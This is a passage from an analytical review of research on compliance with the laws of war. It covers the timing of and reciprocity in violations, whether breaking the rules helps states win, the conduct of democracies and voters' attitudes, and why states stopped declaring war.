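Desperation explains the timing only in part. Britain tightened the blockade as hopes of a quick victory faded, but it had set the first limits on food in the opening weeks, before any stalemate, and it justified the order of March 1915 as a reprisal for the submarine campaign. It also had the opportunity, because its fleet controlled the sea routes to Germany. The blockade then lasted until July 1919, eight months after the armistice, to make Germany accept the peace terms. Britain was no longer losing soldiers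 or in danger of defeat, so desperation can't explain those last months. They are closer to Morrow's model, in which the side near victory has the most to gain from increasing the harm to the enemy.

### When armies first break a rule

Morrow studied the timing of violations with survival analysis, a method that medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. Each case is one side's conduct on one subject, such as prisoners, and he measured how long that side went before its first violation. Sides that never broke the rule count as having kept it until the end of the war. The method estimates the hazard rate, the chance that a side that has kept a rule so far will break it on a given day.

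In the draft chapters that IILJ posted, this daily risk falls by more than a third in the first ten days of a war and by more than half within a month. It is close to a quarter of its starting level after two months and an eighth after a year. Morrow reads this as support for his model, in which a government that gains from a violation has no reason to wait.

Small daily risks still add up, however. The same analysis gives the chance that a side has broken a given rule by each point in a war:

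| Time since the war began | Chance of at least one violation |
|---|---|
| One month | About 15% |
| Six months | Over 30% |
| One year | Over 40% |
| Two years | Over 50% |

In a war that lasts two years, about 70 per cent of the sides that break a rule do so after the first month. But the median war in the data lasted 237 days, and fewer than a third lasted two years, which helps to explain why recorded first violations cluster near the start. Using Morrow and Jo's data, Belanger (2014) found in *Fear, Hope, and War*, a draft for a Harvard workshop, that the typical first violation came 30 days after the two sides began fighting.

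The average risk that a government will break a rule can fall during a war even if no government becomes more restrained. Suppose that 30 governments out of 100 are unscrupulous and have a 5 per cent chance of breaking a rule on any day, while the other 70 have a chance of 0.05 per cent, and that these chances stay the same. The average risk starts at about 1.5 per cent a day and falls to about 0.15 per cent after 60 days, because most of the unscrupulous governments have already broken the rule and are no longer counted. If exhaustion then tripled the risk for the remaining governments in the second year, the average would still be only a tenth of its starting level. Desperation could therefore make governments more likely to break the rule late in a long war, even though the overall risk was far lower than on the first day.

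Morrow's method would also have had trouble detecting a second wave of violations late in long wars, because he fitted a lognormal curve, which can rise and fall only once.

### How quickly the other side follows

Once one side had broken a rule, the other usually did so soon afterwards. Morrow estimates the chance of this at over 40 per cent during the next day, almost five-sixths within five days and 95 per cent within a month. After two months, a side that had still not responded was only slightly more likely to break the rule than one whose enemy had kept it.

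These figures are better evidence of reciprocity than the compliance scores because they take account of which side committed the first violation. Morrow left out cases in which both sides committed their first violation on the same day. But he does not know how large the responses were or whether anyone meant them as retaliation. Both armies take their first prisoners in the first big battle of a war, and each may mistreat them within days for reasons unrelated to the other's conduct.

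The 95 per cent figure is also too high for the data as a whole. Morrow's tables contain 398 pairs of enemies in which at least one side broke a rule, and in 121 of them the other side never did, so at most 70 per cent of sides can have responded. The 95 per cent comes from a fitted curve for a side with average characteristics. The finding that responses came quickly when they came is therefore more believable than the finding that a response was nearly certain.

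When one side responds to a breach within days, the war's losses have little time to build up in between. If many rules collapse this way, with one early breach quickly followed by another, exhaustion can't be the main reason armies first break them.

### First breaches after a year of war

Morrow then looked for cases in which a rule had held for at least a year before one side broke it and went on to a record of low compliance or worse. He found nine:

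| First to break the rule | Enemy | Subject | Date | Violator's position in the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Britain | Prisoners | November 1915 | Favoured |
| Serbia | Austria-Hungary | Prisoners | November 1915 | Clearly losing |
| Italy | Austria-Hungary | Prisoners | June 1916 | Even |
| France | Turkey | Prisoners | September 1916 | Even |
| Germany | Italy | Prisoners | October 1917 | Favoured |
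| North Vietnam | United States, South Vietnam and allies | Civilians | December 1967 | Even |
| Cambodia | Vietnam | Civilians | April 1977 | Even |
| Iran | Iraq | Prisoners | March 1983 | Even |
| Iraq | Iran | Chemical weapons | October 1983 | Unfavoured |

None of the nine violators was clearly winning, although Morrow's model predicts that late violators will be, and only Serbia was clearly losing. Morrow concludes that the cases support neither his model nor the common belief that losing states break the rules to stave off defeat. Five of the violations came while the fighting was even, which gives some support to Downes, who expects stalemate to make governments desperate. That support is limited because six of the nine violations concern prisoners and only two concern civilians.

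Some of these armies may not have had the opportunity earlier. Morrow explains that Germany took its first large group of Italian prisoners at the Battle of Caporetto, and Turkey its first large group of British prisoners when the town of Kut surrendered. Kut fell in April 1916, five months after the date in his table, so his other dates may also be inaccurate.

Belanger compared the dates of 229 first violations with the turning point of each war, which he defined as the start of the battle after which one side won every remaining battle. About 77 per cent came before that point, 6 per cent on the same date and 17 per cent after it. The eventual military winner committed about three-quarters of the 39 that came afterwards. That supports Morrow's prediction about late violations better than his own nine cases do, although a winning army also has more chances to commit violations because it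 overruns more towns and captures more soldiers.

### Small breaches and large campaigns

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because Morrow dates the first breach while Downes explains large campaigns. Morrow's draft describes the dating rule in two ways. It says he uses the first major violation when a side committed both major and minor ones, but it also warns that the first violation may be minor compared with what the same side did later. Either way, a single date can't show escalation.

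Belanger dates German mining of British ports to 5 August 1914, just as Britain entered the war. Hunger in Germany became severe more than two years later. Researchers who study first violations would conclude that restraint at sea failed almost at once, while those who study civilian deaths would focus on the later years.

The American bombing of Japan shows the same gap. It killed over 300,000 Japanese civilians and made 15 million people homeless in the last five months of the Second World War. The United States had by then been at war for more than three years, but the campaign is not among Morrow's nine late cases, presumably because the coders had recorded an earlier, smaller breach by one side or the other.

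The bombing also exposes a weakness in Downes's theory. The United States was winning, so it was not desperate to avoid defeat, though it did want to spare its soldiers an invasion of Japan. Downes counts saving one's own soldiers as part of desperation, so his theory covers both winners and losers. But almost every government at war wants fewer casualties, so this motive does little to predict which ones will attack civilians unless researchers can measure how strong it is.

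Some of Morrow's other results support Downes. Compliance was worse in more intense wars, which Morrow measures by battle deaths per 1,000 people, and among states that lost. Among the losers, the weaker a state was, the more violations it committed. These effects are smaller than the differences between subjects or the response to the enemy's conduct under joint ratification. The results also describe whole wars, so they can't show that heavy losses came before the violations. The violations may instead have caused the losses, since soldiers who expect the enemy to shoot prisoners may fight to the death.

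Morrow and Jo recorded only the date of the first violation, so their data show a good deal about how restraint starts to fail but little about how far it fails as a war goes on. A better test of desperation would use the date when each side's violations became massive and the losses it had suffered by then.

### Does breaking the rules help a state win?

A desperate government attacks civilians because it hopes to win sooner. In a chapter of *Rethinking Violence*, Downes and Kathryn McNabb Cochran examined whether this works in wars between states.

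Some individual violations have benefited the violator. The United States began unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within days of Pearl Harbor. American ships in the Pacific were vulnerable to the same treatment, but Japan did not use its submarines against Allied merchant shipping, and Morrow judges that the United States gained a huge advantage. He also counts three cases, two in 1967 and one in 1974, in which an army gained territory by breaking a ceasefire or refusing to enforce it where its forces were stronger.

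Belanger argues that such gains are the exception, because soldiers surrender more readily if they expect decent treatment and a government is more willing to settle with an enemy it can trust. He tested this on 222 cases of one state's conduct toward one enemy, in 48 wars from 1899 to 1991. He squared Morrow's compliance scores so that the worst conduct counted most, then subtracted the enemy's score from each side's own. His main model controls for 14 factors, including military and economic strength, allies and which side started the war.

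Sides that kept the rules better than their enemies won or drew more often. In Belanger's model, a side's chance of winning or drawing rises by about 18 percentage points when its record on one subject improves from many major violations that are common to some major violations that are infrequent, while the enemy's record stays the same. When he averaged his model with three that other scholars had built to explain victory, the gain was about 10 points.

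He repeated the analysis for each subject. The next table shows the estimated gain when a side that commonly committed major violations commits them only occasionally, with the margin of uncertainty:

| Subject | Gain in main model (points) | Average gain in four models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural property | 34 ± 14 | 20 ± 13 |
| The wounded | 25 ± 7 | 6 ± 8 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 17 ± 9 | 10 ± 10 |
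| Prisoners of war | 15 ± 7 | 10 ± 7 |
| Aerial bombardment | 15 ± 13 | 1 ± 11 |
| Civilians | 10 ± 10 | 7 ± 7 |
| Conduct on the high seas | 1 ± 5 | −2 ± 7 |

The results for prisoners make sense, since good treatment gives enemy soldiers a reason to surrender. It is much harder to believe that sparing churches and museums helps a state win more than sparing prisoners does. More likely, something else about these armies or wars explains both the restraint and the victories. For bombing and war at sea, where governments had most reason to expect a military advantage, the average gain is close to zero. Belanger suggests that a naval blockade may weaken the enemy but also harden its will, so the two effects cancel out. For ceasefires, better compliance is associated with defeat, but this result rests on only 71 cases.

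The result also depends heavily on the two world wars, which supply 52 of the 77 worst scores in the data. Germany, one of the worst offenders, lost both. When Belanger left these wars out, a side's own conduct no longer had a clear effect on its chances of winning. He also found little effect in one of the three models he borrowed, published by Downes in 2009, until he changed its statistical method and added two controls. A result that appears only after such changes is weaker evidence than one that appears in the original model.

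*Do Terrorists Win?* (2016), a draft study of rebel groups, finds a similar pattern in civil wars. It compares rebels who used terrorism with rebels who did not, controlling for factors that might affect both the choice of terrorism and the outcome. Wars involving terrorism lasted longer, and the groups that used it were generally less likely to achieve their political aims. Rebels can't blockade a country or bomb its cities from the air, so the finding is a poor guide to what governments gain from doing so.

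If Downes is right that states in trouble break the rules, violations would be associated with defeat even if they did not harm the side committing them. Belanger tested for this reverse causation by predicting each side's chance of winning from his other variables, such as its strength and allies. These forecasts did not generally predict its compliance. He also found that 94 per cent of the worst violations he could date had begun before the war's turning point. Neither test rules out desperation, because a government becomes desperate when a war goes worse than its strength had led it to expect, which forecasts based on strength would miss. This happens during years of stalemate, before the turning point.

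## Do democracies follow the laws of war more closely?

In a democracy, voters can remove a leader who disgraces them by starving a city, or one who spares the city and loses the war. Scholars have therefore made opposite predictions about whether democracies will follow the laws of war more or less closely than other states. Their findings also conflict, largely because they measured different things.

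### Arguments in both directions

In draft chapters posted by IILJ, Morrow gives three reasons why democracies might behave better. People who are used to settling disputes within limits at home may carry that habit into war. A government that lives under law may also take its treaties seriously, whereas an autocrat tends to treat law as a tool for keeping power. Finally, voters can remove a leader who breaks a public promise more easily than a dictator's subjects can, so democratic leaders should face higher audience costs.

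These arguments lead to different predictions about rules that a state has not ratified. If habits of restraint matter most, a democracy should spare civilians with or without a treaty. If respect for law or fear of audience costs matters most, its restraint should depend on whether it has ratified the treaty.

Morrow also argues that an elected leader needs the support of about half the voters, while a dictator can stay in power with the support of a small group. The soldiers and civilians who suffer from an enemy's crimes are therefore more likely to be an elected leader's supporters than a dictator's, so an elected leader may be slower to break a rule first and quicker to retaliate.

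But elected leaders do not need the votes of enemy civilians. If bombing a city might bring the army home sooner, an elected leader may have more reason to do it than a dictator who can ignore his own army's casualties. Leaders of other states also have reason to fear defeat, though. Valentino and colleagues cite Hein Goemans's finding that democratic leaders are more likely to lose power after losing a major war, but that leaders of semi-repressive states are more likely to be exiled or executed.

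### Ratified rules, unratified rules and bombing

In Morrow's main model, ratification matters more for democracies than for other states, and democracies have the worst record of any group on rules they have not ratified. A democracy's failure to ratify worsens its conduct about as much as an extra 14 battle deaths per 1,000 people. This effect is smaller than the difference in compliance between the areas of the law that states follow most and least closely.

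Nondemocracies that had attached a reservation to a treaty committed somewhat more violations than those that had not, while democracies with reservations behaved no worse than those without them. Morrow infers that democracies use reservations to settle specific objections to treaties they otherwise intend to follow.

The poor record of democracies without a treaty appears only when the model compares conduct on the same subject. It does not show up in the plain averages because about half the pairs of enemies in which neither side had ratified concern bombing, one of the subjects with better compliance. Among pairs in which neither side had ratified, those that included a democracy averaged a combined total of 3.64, slightly better than the 3.85 for other pairs. Where both sides had ratified, both groups averaged 3.78.

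Aerial bombing also explains part of the gap. No treaty covered it, so every democracy that bombed counts as a state that had not ratified. When Morrow leaves bombing out, the extra violations by democracies that had not ratified shrink by about a third. He later writes that bombing accounts for "much but not all" of the pattern, which overstates a reduction of about a third.

Democracies carried out most of the century's major bombing campaigns, and the United States bombed extensively in every war it fought from the Second World War on. Morrow lists five cases in which one side's bombing broke the rules badly while the other side held back. Italy was the violator in Ethiopia. The other violators were the Western Allies against Italy, the United Nations forces in Korea, the United States and its allies in Vietnam, and Israel against Syria in Lebanon in 1982.

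The victims in these cases could do little to retaliate. Israel shot down 29 Syrian aircraft without losing any, and Syria then stopped flying over Lebanon. The list may therefore show how states with air superiority behave, and many of those states happened to be democracies.

Still, it counts against the idea that democratic habits produce restraint without a treaty. Much of the remaining difference could come from which treaties democracies choose to join, since a democratic government whose courts and legislature might hold it to a treaty has good reason to stay out of one it expects to break. The United States resisted discussing bombing in the talks on the 1949 Conventions for similar reasons.

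According to Morrow, a democracy may even do harm when it is the only one to ratify. The average total was 4.64 when the only ratifier was a democracy and 4.16 when it was another kind of state, a difference he attributes to democracies' unwillingness to retaliate. The draft says that the only ratifier was a democracy in 92 pairs and another kind of state in 14, but its overall average of 4.23 fits only if these counts are reversed. The worse average, 4.64, therefore probably rests on 14 pairs, too few to support a warning against democratic restraint.

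### Counting violations and counting the dead

Valentino and colleagues found no evidence that a state's type of government explained how many enemy civilians it killed. *Restraint or Propellant?* (Downes 2007) covered wars between states over the same period, 1900 to 2003, and found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 civilians. Democracies killed more civilians in wars of attrition than in other wars, and in wars of attrition they killed about as many as autocracies did, perhaps more.

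Downes saw this as qualified support for the view that elected leaders attack civilians because voters hold them responsible for the war's costs. His results did not support some scholars' argument that democracies choose easy wars, which they win quickly with few civilian deaths. Nor did democracies appear to kill fewer civilians in more recent wars, as one would expect if the 1949 Conventions or changing values had restrained them.

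Studies of the same wars can disagree in this way if they measure different outcomes. In a hypothetical set of wars, ten autocracies each kill 20,000 enemy civilians, seven democracies each kill 5,000, and three democracies each kill 500,000. On the logarithmic scale that Valentino and colleagues used, both groups average about 20,000 deaths, so they would find no difference. A study of tolls above 50,000 would find three democracies and no autocracies. In total, the democracies would have killed about 1.5 million civilians and the autocracies 200,000, although seven of the ten democracies would have killed fewer than any autocracy.

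Unlike a death toll, Morrow's scores cover subjects in which few people die, such as the treatment of cultural property, and separate rules that a state has ratified from rules it has not. Democracies could therefore keep most of the rules they had ratified and still kill large numbers of civilians.

Democracies may mostly keep their treaty commitments but still kill many people in ways that treaties don't restrict. The British blockade of Germany and the American bombing of Japan, among the deadliest campaigns by democracies, each killed hundreds of thousands of people by means that the treaties of the time hardly covered. Wallace's finding that democracies generally treated prisoners better also fits this explanation, since treaties regulated captivity in detail. The explanation would be wrong if the large death tolls came mainly from acts that democracies had promised not to commit.

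### Do voters object to violations?

If audience costs explain why democracies follow the rules they ratify, voters must care when their government breaks one. Survey experiments test this by randomly varying what respondents are told about the same event and comparing their answers. Because the researcher decides who hears about the law, these experiments avoid the problem that states choose which treaties to join.

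In *Using Experiments to Study the Influence of International Law*, Chilton describes an early survey experiment. Respondents read a scenario in which rebels attack the capital of an American ally, the US president bombs them, and they take shelter in civilian homes. Some respondents read that the president stopped bombing and the ally's government fell. Others read that he continued, civilians died and the government survived. Some also read that failing to distinguish civilians from fighters violates treaties the United States has signed, or norms in treaties it has not ratified. Everyone then rates the president's handling of the situation on a seven-point scale.

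Chilton and Linos (2021), in *Preferences and Compliance with International Law*, review the experiment Chilton published in 2015 along with others on wartime conduct. All the respondents below were American, and the shifts are in percentage points toward what the law requires:

| What respondents judged | Sample | Shift after a legal argument |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that harm civilians out of proportion (Chilton's 2015 experiment) | 1,813 | 12 |
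| Drone strikes | 2,394 | 6 to 8 |
| Torture of captured fighters | 2,817 | 6 |
| Torture, when the ban is described as precise | 6,101 | 8 |
| Torture, in a later survey by other researchers | 2,159 | 2, possibly chance |

These shifts would matter in a close election. They may understate the law's influence, since many people already know that torture is illegal and learn nothing new from a reminder. They may also overstate it, because respondents answer right after reading one argument and see no counterargument. Chilton's 12-point shift, the largest in the table, came from paid survey-takers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, although such samples have often given much the same results as representative ones.

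Respondents may also care about something other than the broken promise. In another experiment, on solitary confinement in American prisons, Chilton found no sign that people changed their minds because they thought commitments should be honoured. They were more likely to think that the practice fell short of international standards. The researcher Roblin ran six experiments on civilian deaths, described in Inkstick's *Deep Dive: Do Civilian Deaths Reduce Support for the Pentagon?* Support for using force fell as the deaths went from accidental to foreseeable to intentional, and Roblin attributes this to moral revulsion more than to concern for the law. If so, voters may punish cruelty whether or not their government has ratified a treaty, and their reactions would be a poor explanation for Morrow's finding that ratification matters.

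Outside the United States, the law's effect on opinion is less reliable. In one experiment about governments repressing protesters, the argument that they had broken human rights law moved opinion 8 points toward the law in India, had no effect in Argentina and moved it 4 points the other way in Israel. Knowledge of the law may also affect attitudes toward some abuses more than others. *Condemning or Condoning the Perpetrators* (Wallace 2019) used Red Cross surveys from eleven countries and found that people who knew more about the laws of war approved less of abusing prisoners, but differed little from others on violence against civilians. These surveys were not experiments, so people who already disliked abuse may simply have learned more about the law.

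### When their own soldiers are at risk

In a 2015 survey, a representative sample of Americans chose between continuing a hypothetical invasion of Iran, at an estimated loss of 20,000 American soldiers, and dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, killing an estimated 100,000 civilians. *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* reports that 56 per cent preferred the nuclear strike, and that 67 per cent of another group preferred conventional bombing that would kill the same number of civilians. Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, concluded that a majority put American troops and war aims ahead of foreign civilians. Valentino also led the study of civilian deaths that found no effect of regime type.

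The experiment also asked whether people would support a president who ordered a strike they had not preferred. Just over 59 per cent would have backed the nuclear strike, whether it killed 100,000 civilians or two million, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons*. This is the most direct evidence here on whether voters punish leaders, and it suggests that most Americans would have supported a president who ordered such an attack to save American soldiers.

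Part of the support for the nuclear strike came from giving respondents only two options. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that in another version, 41.1 per cent were willing to accept a deal that left Iran's supreme leader as a spiritual figure without political power. If these people had come proportionally from supporters and opponents of the strike, the share preferring it would have fallen from 56 to about 33 per cent. Real governments usually have more than two options, and their opponents at home can point them out.

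Charli Carpenter and Alex Montgomery called the original finding highly misleading and found in their own research that Americans care deeply about protecting civilians (summarized by UMass Amherst). *Breaking Bad*, an article on the same dispute, argues that survey experiments can themselves prime Americans to accept war crimes. This is plausible, since offering the destruction of a city as one of two choices may suggest that it is acceptable. The scenario was also extreme, so the responses are better evidence of how far voters will go under pressure than of what they want in an ordinary war.

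Newer experiments confirm that civilian deaths matter to voters when they are not asked to weigh those deaths against their own soldiers' lives. *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog 2026) reports an experiment that randomly varied the expected civilian casualties, the effectiveness and the weapon in a series of strikes. Expected civilian casualties influenced Americans' support most. Respondents also judged some weapons unacceptable as a category, which is consistent with the law's special treatment of poison gas.

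Public opinion in autocracies may not differ much from opinion in democracies. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (Peace Research Center Prague, 2026) summarizes a survey by Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues of people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Warnings about targeting risks, such as hitting the wrong people, affected support for these weapons similarly in all four countries. If that holds for other weapons, people in democracies and autocracies would have much the same values, and any advantage democracies have in compliance must come from the power of their voters.

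There is little evidence that public opinion makes governments follow the laws of war. Chilton and Linos found little research connecting changes in opinion on international law to changes in policy, and note that raising support for a policy from 20 to 30 per cent may not sway a government. The British public disliked the shackling of German prisoners in 1942, but pressure from Canada seems to have done more to end it. Voters probably make violations a little politically riskier for leaders when the military gain is small, but they do not seem to do so when a leader can say that the alternative is more dead soldiers.

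### Does an enemy's violation release voters from the rule?

In Morrow's model, democracies comply better once they have ratified a treaty, but when both sides have ratified, they respond to an enemy's violations about as strongly as other states do. Audience costs can explain both findings only if voters excuse their government once the enemy has broken the rule. Likewise, respect for law can explain both only if a law-abiding government believes the enemy's breach ends its own duty.

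Chu (2019), in *A Clash of Norms?*, used survey experiments to study how Americans think their country should treat prisoners of war. Their views depended on how the enemy treated the prisoners it held. The effect was largest among people who believed that the United States had a legal duty to treat prisoners humanely, although the 1949 Geneva Convention, which the United States has ratified, forbids reprisals against prisoners. Chu (2018), in *Essays on liberal norms, public opinion, and the law of war*, makes the stronger claim that knowing the law can make people more willing to endorse violations in return. On this evidence, many Americans think the Convention binds their country only if the enemy also complies, as many governments once thought of the Geneva Protocol on gas.

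Earlier experiments had found no such effect, and Chu blames their control groups, which received no information about the enemy. Suppose 20 per cent of people would approve of abusing prisoners if they knew the enemy treated captured Americans well, and 40 per cent would if they knew it tortured them. A researcher tells one group about the torture and tells the other nothing. If the second group assumes the worst anyway, about 40 per cent of each group will approve, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the enemy's conduct makes no difference. Researchers can avoid this error by telling one group that the enemy tortures prisoners and the other that it treats them well.

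Chilton's 2015 experiment supports the same conclusion. Adding a moral argument to the legal one did not shift opinion further, but telling respondents that the other side had committed to following the law increased the shift from 12 to 16 points. This gain is modest, and it does not show how people react to an actual atrocity because respondents were told about a promise of restraint.

Voters' response to the enemy's conduct can also favour restraint. *On Reciprocity and Practical Morality* (2019), a reply to another survey by Sagan and Valentino, suggests that people would judge differently if a question invited them to treat others as they would want to be treated, for example as prisoners. If the enemy treats captured soldiers decently, a government that wants public support for doing the same may therefore do well to publicize it.

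Some publics still want their own side to follow the laws of war, at least in part, after the enemy breaks them. The British public disliked the shackling of German prisoners even though Germany had chained its captives first. Britons also did not call for shooting German prisoners after Germany killed the officers from Stalag Luft III. Lisa Hultman's project *Justifying War Crimes* is examining whether people accept violations when the other side has committed them too. So far, the evidence that voters' support for the law depends on the enemy's compliance comes mainly from surveys of Americans about hypothetical wars.

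## Have the laws of war discouraged declarations of war?

A government that finds a treaty too demanding can also avoid it without openly breaking it, by never admitting that it is at war. In a 2012 article, *Why States No Longer Declare War*, and a 2018 book, *Wars of Law*, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that states stopped declaring war as the laws of war multiplied. A declaration concedes that those laws apply and brings the burden of complying with them, while a government that calls its campaign something else can still dispute that they apply. The Monkey Cage's *Why States No Longer Declare War* (2013), a blog post about the article, quotes Fazal's claim that humanitarian law created "disincentives to comply with the long-held norm of declaring war".

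That norm is itself part of the laws of war. A 1907 Hague convention forbids states to start hostilities without a clear warning, either a declaration of war that gives reasons or an ultimatum that threatens one. Until the late 1940s, states formally declared about half of the wars between them, according to Toynbee Prize Foundation's *The Human Condition and the Laws of War* (2018), an interview with Fazal. Since then, declarations have almost disappeared.

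The number of declarations is a poor guide to this change. Gibler and Miller (2023), in *Codebook for War Declaration Militarized Interstate Incidents (MIIs)*, identified the known declarations from 1816 to 2014 and found that most were political statements by states that were not fighting. The most common kind was a declaration against an Axis power, made so that the state could attend the conference that founded the United Nations. Several Latin American states declared war just after Pearl Harbor to show solidarity with the United States. Some of the fall in declarations after 1945 therefore reflects the end of a world war that had prompted such statements. Fazal's figure avoids most of this problem because it is a share of wars.

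### Why the law became more costly

The first modern treaties gave states at war privileges as well as duties. Fazal (2014), in *The Fall and Rise of Peace Treaties*, notes that the 1856 Paris rules on naval warfare let navies seize a generous range of goods as contraband. From about 1900, treaties concentrated on protecting the victims of war, and later ones demanded more of armies. Fazal attributes this partly to a change in who wrote them. Soldiers were often central to the early conferences, but by 1949 nearly all the drafters were civilians, and humanitarian organisations had gained influence. She describes a split between "law-makers" and the "law-takers" who must obey the rules in battle.

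One of her examples of rising standards is weak. She cites the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal's judgment on the Croatian general Ante Gotovina as establishing that a 5 per cent error rate in artillery fire can make an attack illegal, but the appeals judges rejected the standard behind that figure and acquitted him in November 2012.

### The decline of peace treaties

Wars between states have also become less likely to end with a peace treaty. About three-quarters did in the nineteenth century, compared with about 40 per cent in the twentieth century and only 15 per cent after 1950. Fazal, who published this finding in 2013, explains it in the same way. A peace treaty acknowledges that there was a war, which makes it harder to deny afterwards that the laws of war applied. By the end of a war, a government knows what its soldiers did, so it may have more reason to avoid a peace treaty than a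 declaration of war.

Her statistical test covers every pair of enemies in wars between states from 1816 to 2007. Pairs in wars like the Korean War, which ended soon after states adopted the 1949 Conventions, were 50 per cent less likely to conclude a peace treaty than pairs in wars like the Crimean War, which ended in 1856 as codification began. She also compared states at war by how many treaties on the laws of war they had ratified. Those at the 75th percentile were 60 per cent less likely to sign a peace treaty than those at the 25th.

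She checked several other explanations for the decline:

| Possible cause | Link with peace treaties |
|---|---|
| Membership of the UN | None, or slightly more treaties |
| UN Security Council resolutions that replace treaties | Counting them as treaties did not change the results |
| Decisive victory, or a new government imposed by the enemy | None |
| One state ceases to exist | 50% less likely, but such cases have become rarer since 1945 |
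| Territory changes hands | About 40% more likely |
| Both sides are major powers | More likely |
| Democracy, or the length of the war | None |

Conquest and wars between major powers have both become less common, which explains part of the decline in declarations of war. Fazal thinks it explains only a little.

However, her measure of the law may only separate later wars from earlier ones, because the number of treaties and the number of states that had ratified them both grew over time. The same pattern would appear if the real cause were the UN Charter or nuclear weapons.

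A more telling finding is that states that violated the laws of war were significantly less likely to conclude peace treaties, especially when they broke rules that provide for punishment or restitution. Governments trying to avoid liability would behave this way, but wars with many atrocities may also leave enemies too bitter to agree on a treaty.

Fazal uses two cases to show how the motive works. In 1900 several Western states and Japan sent a force to relieve their legations in Beijing, which Chinese fighters known as the Boxers were besieging. All of these states had just signed the Hague code of 1899, and all their armies except Japan's committed gross violations of it on the way. The allies settled with China through a "Final Protocol" that was deliberately not a peace treaty and, as one historian wrote, served to deny that a war had legally existed. The governments avoided the word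 "war", but they had little legal liability to escape, because the 1899 code applied only between its members and China was not yet one.

In 1971 India and Pakistan declared war on each other, and in 1972 they signed a peace treaty. India went on holding more than 90,000 Pakistani prisoners, although the 1949 Convention required it to send them home promptly. India argued that Bangladesh, which the war had created, had a right to try them. After a year of failed talks, Pakistan took the case to the International Court of Justice. Within three months India had reopened talks, and the two governments soon settled all but a few hundred cases. Fazal concludes that the formal declaration and treaty left India no way to claim that the Convention did not apply. But India's argument was about Bangladesh's right to hold trials, and the Convention would have bound India even without a declaration of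 war. The threat of a court hearing seems enough to explain why India gave way.

### Does silence release a state from the law?

The 1949 Conventions apply to any armed conflict between their parties, declared or not. Fazal accepts this but argues that the drafters deliberately left "armed conflict" vague, so a government that speaks of a police action, counterterrorism or humanitarian intervention can at least dispute whether the law applies. A government can do this after a border clash or a raid on an armed group in another country, but it is hard to see how the vagueness helps one that has sent 150,000 troops across a frontier.

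The timing also fits her theory poorly. The Hague codes applied in case of "war", so before 1949 a government could hope to escape them by denying that a war existed. If governments mainly wanted to escape the law, they should have had the most reason to avoid declarations then. Instead, states went on declaring about half their wars, and largely stopped once a declaration no longer determined whether the main treaties applied. Fazal can answer that the early codes asked less of armies, so governments had less to escape.

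She first noticed the puzzle when the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001 without declaring war and initially refused to apply the Geneva Conventions. But the US government based that refusal, which Peeler also discusses, on who the captives were, and it could have made the same argument after declaring war.

### The Charter, domestic law and surprise

The UN Charter of 1945 forbids states to use force against one another, with a main exception in Article 51 for self-defence against an armed attack. Irajpanah and Schultz (2021) argue in *Off the Menu* that this changed the meaning of a declaration of war. In their account, declarations had been routine but came to signal extreme aims, which could make escalation harder to control and allies harder to recruit. Claiming self-defence became a better way to justify the same operation. To support this argument, they re-examine the pattern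 of declarations, analyse self-defence claims under Article 51 and present case studies of undeclared wars.

Fazal's finding that UN members were no less likely than other states to sign peace treaties seems to be only weak evidence against Irajpanah and Schultz. A new norm could affect members and non-members alike, and the finding does not concern declarations. Irajpanah and Schultz also explain why governments took up the language of self-defence. A wish to avoid humanitarian law does not explain this, because a state that claims self-defence admits that it is using force against another state, and therefore that the Conventions apply.

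Domestic law matters most in the United States. John Yoo, writing for the Hoover Institution in 2025, notes that the country has used force abroad more than 100 times but declared war in only five cases. He argues that the Constitution does not require a declaration before the president can order military action. Hathaway (2023), a legal scholar who is more critical of this practice, finds that presidents rely on self-defence when congressional authorization is weak. The United States was using force without declaring war before most of the modern treaties existed, which counts against Fazal's argument. But many of the 100 uses of force were too small to count as wars, and American law can't explain why other states stopped declaring war.

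The speed of modern war gives an attacker a reason not to warn its enemy. Khachatryan (2026), in *The Best Available Self-Defense*, reports that the war between Iran and the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 with close to 900 strikes in 12 hours, which killed Iran's Supreme Leader and many senior commanders. A warning would have given them time to hide. But the need for surprise cannot explain why states don't declare war after the first attack. Japan attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur in 1904 and declared war two days later, and it did much the same at Pearl Harbor.

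### Russia's "special military operation"

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, President Vladimir Putin announced a "special military operation". Combe notes in *The Russian Reversal* that Russia has tried to justify the invasion partly as collective self-defence of breakaway republics in eastern Ukraine. Irajpanah and Schultz expect this kind of claim.

The label was meant for Russians as much as for foreign lawyers. Within days, the media regulator told news outlets not to call the invasion a war, and in early March parliament made spreading "false information" about the armed forces a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Avoiding the word also let the government present the invasion as a limited task for professional soldiers, until it called up 300,000 reservists in September. Putin used the word "war" in public that December.

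It is hard to find an effect of the label on how Russia fought. Wallace's factors, such as annexation, predict that Russian forces would abuse prisoners with or without the label. Russia's supreme court declared the Azov unit a terrorist organisation in August 2022, which helped the government treat captured Azov members as criminals, but a government can do the same in a declared war.

Earlier wars also suggest that declaring war makes little difference to how captured soldiers are treated. Japan declared war on the United States and Britain in December 1941, and more than a quarter of its Western prisoners died. Britain and Argentina never declared war in 1982, yet Wallace cites Britain's treatment of Argentine prisoners as an example of little abuse. These two cases make a large effect unlikely, but they cannot rule out a modest one.

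### The undeclared wars of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, India and Pakistan exchanged missile and drone strikes for four days without declarations of war, unlike in 1971. On 13 June, Israel attacked Iran. Just Security's *2026 JAB Syllabus Supplement* (2025) lists two legal responses to the attack. Adil Haque called it unlawful, while Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany asked whether it began a new war or a new stage of an existing one. The question matters because a state that starts a war needs a legal justification, whereas a state already at war may claim it needs no new one. This ambiguity may help a government defend its decision to attack, but the rules on prisoners and civilians are the same either way.

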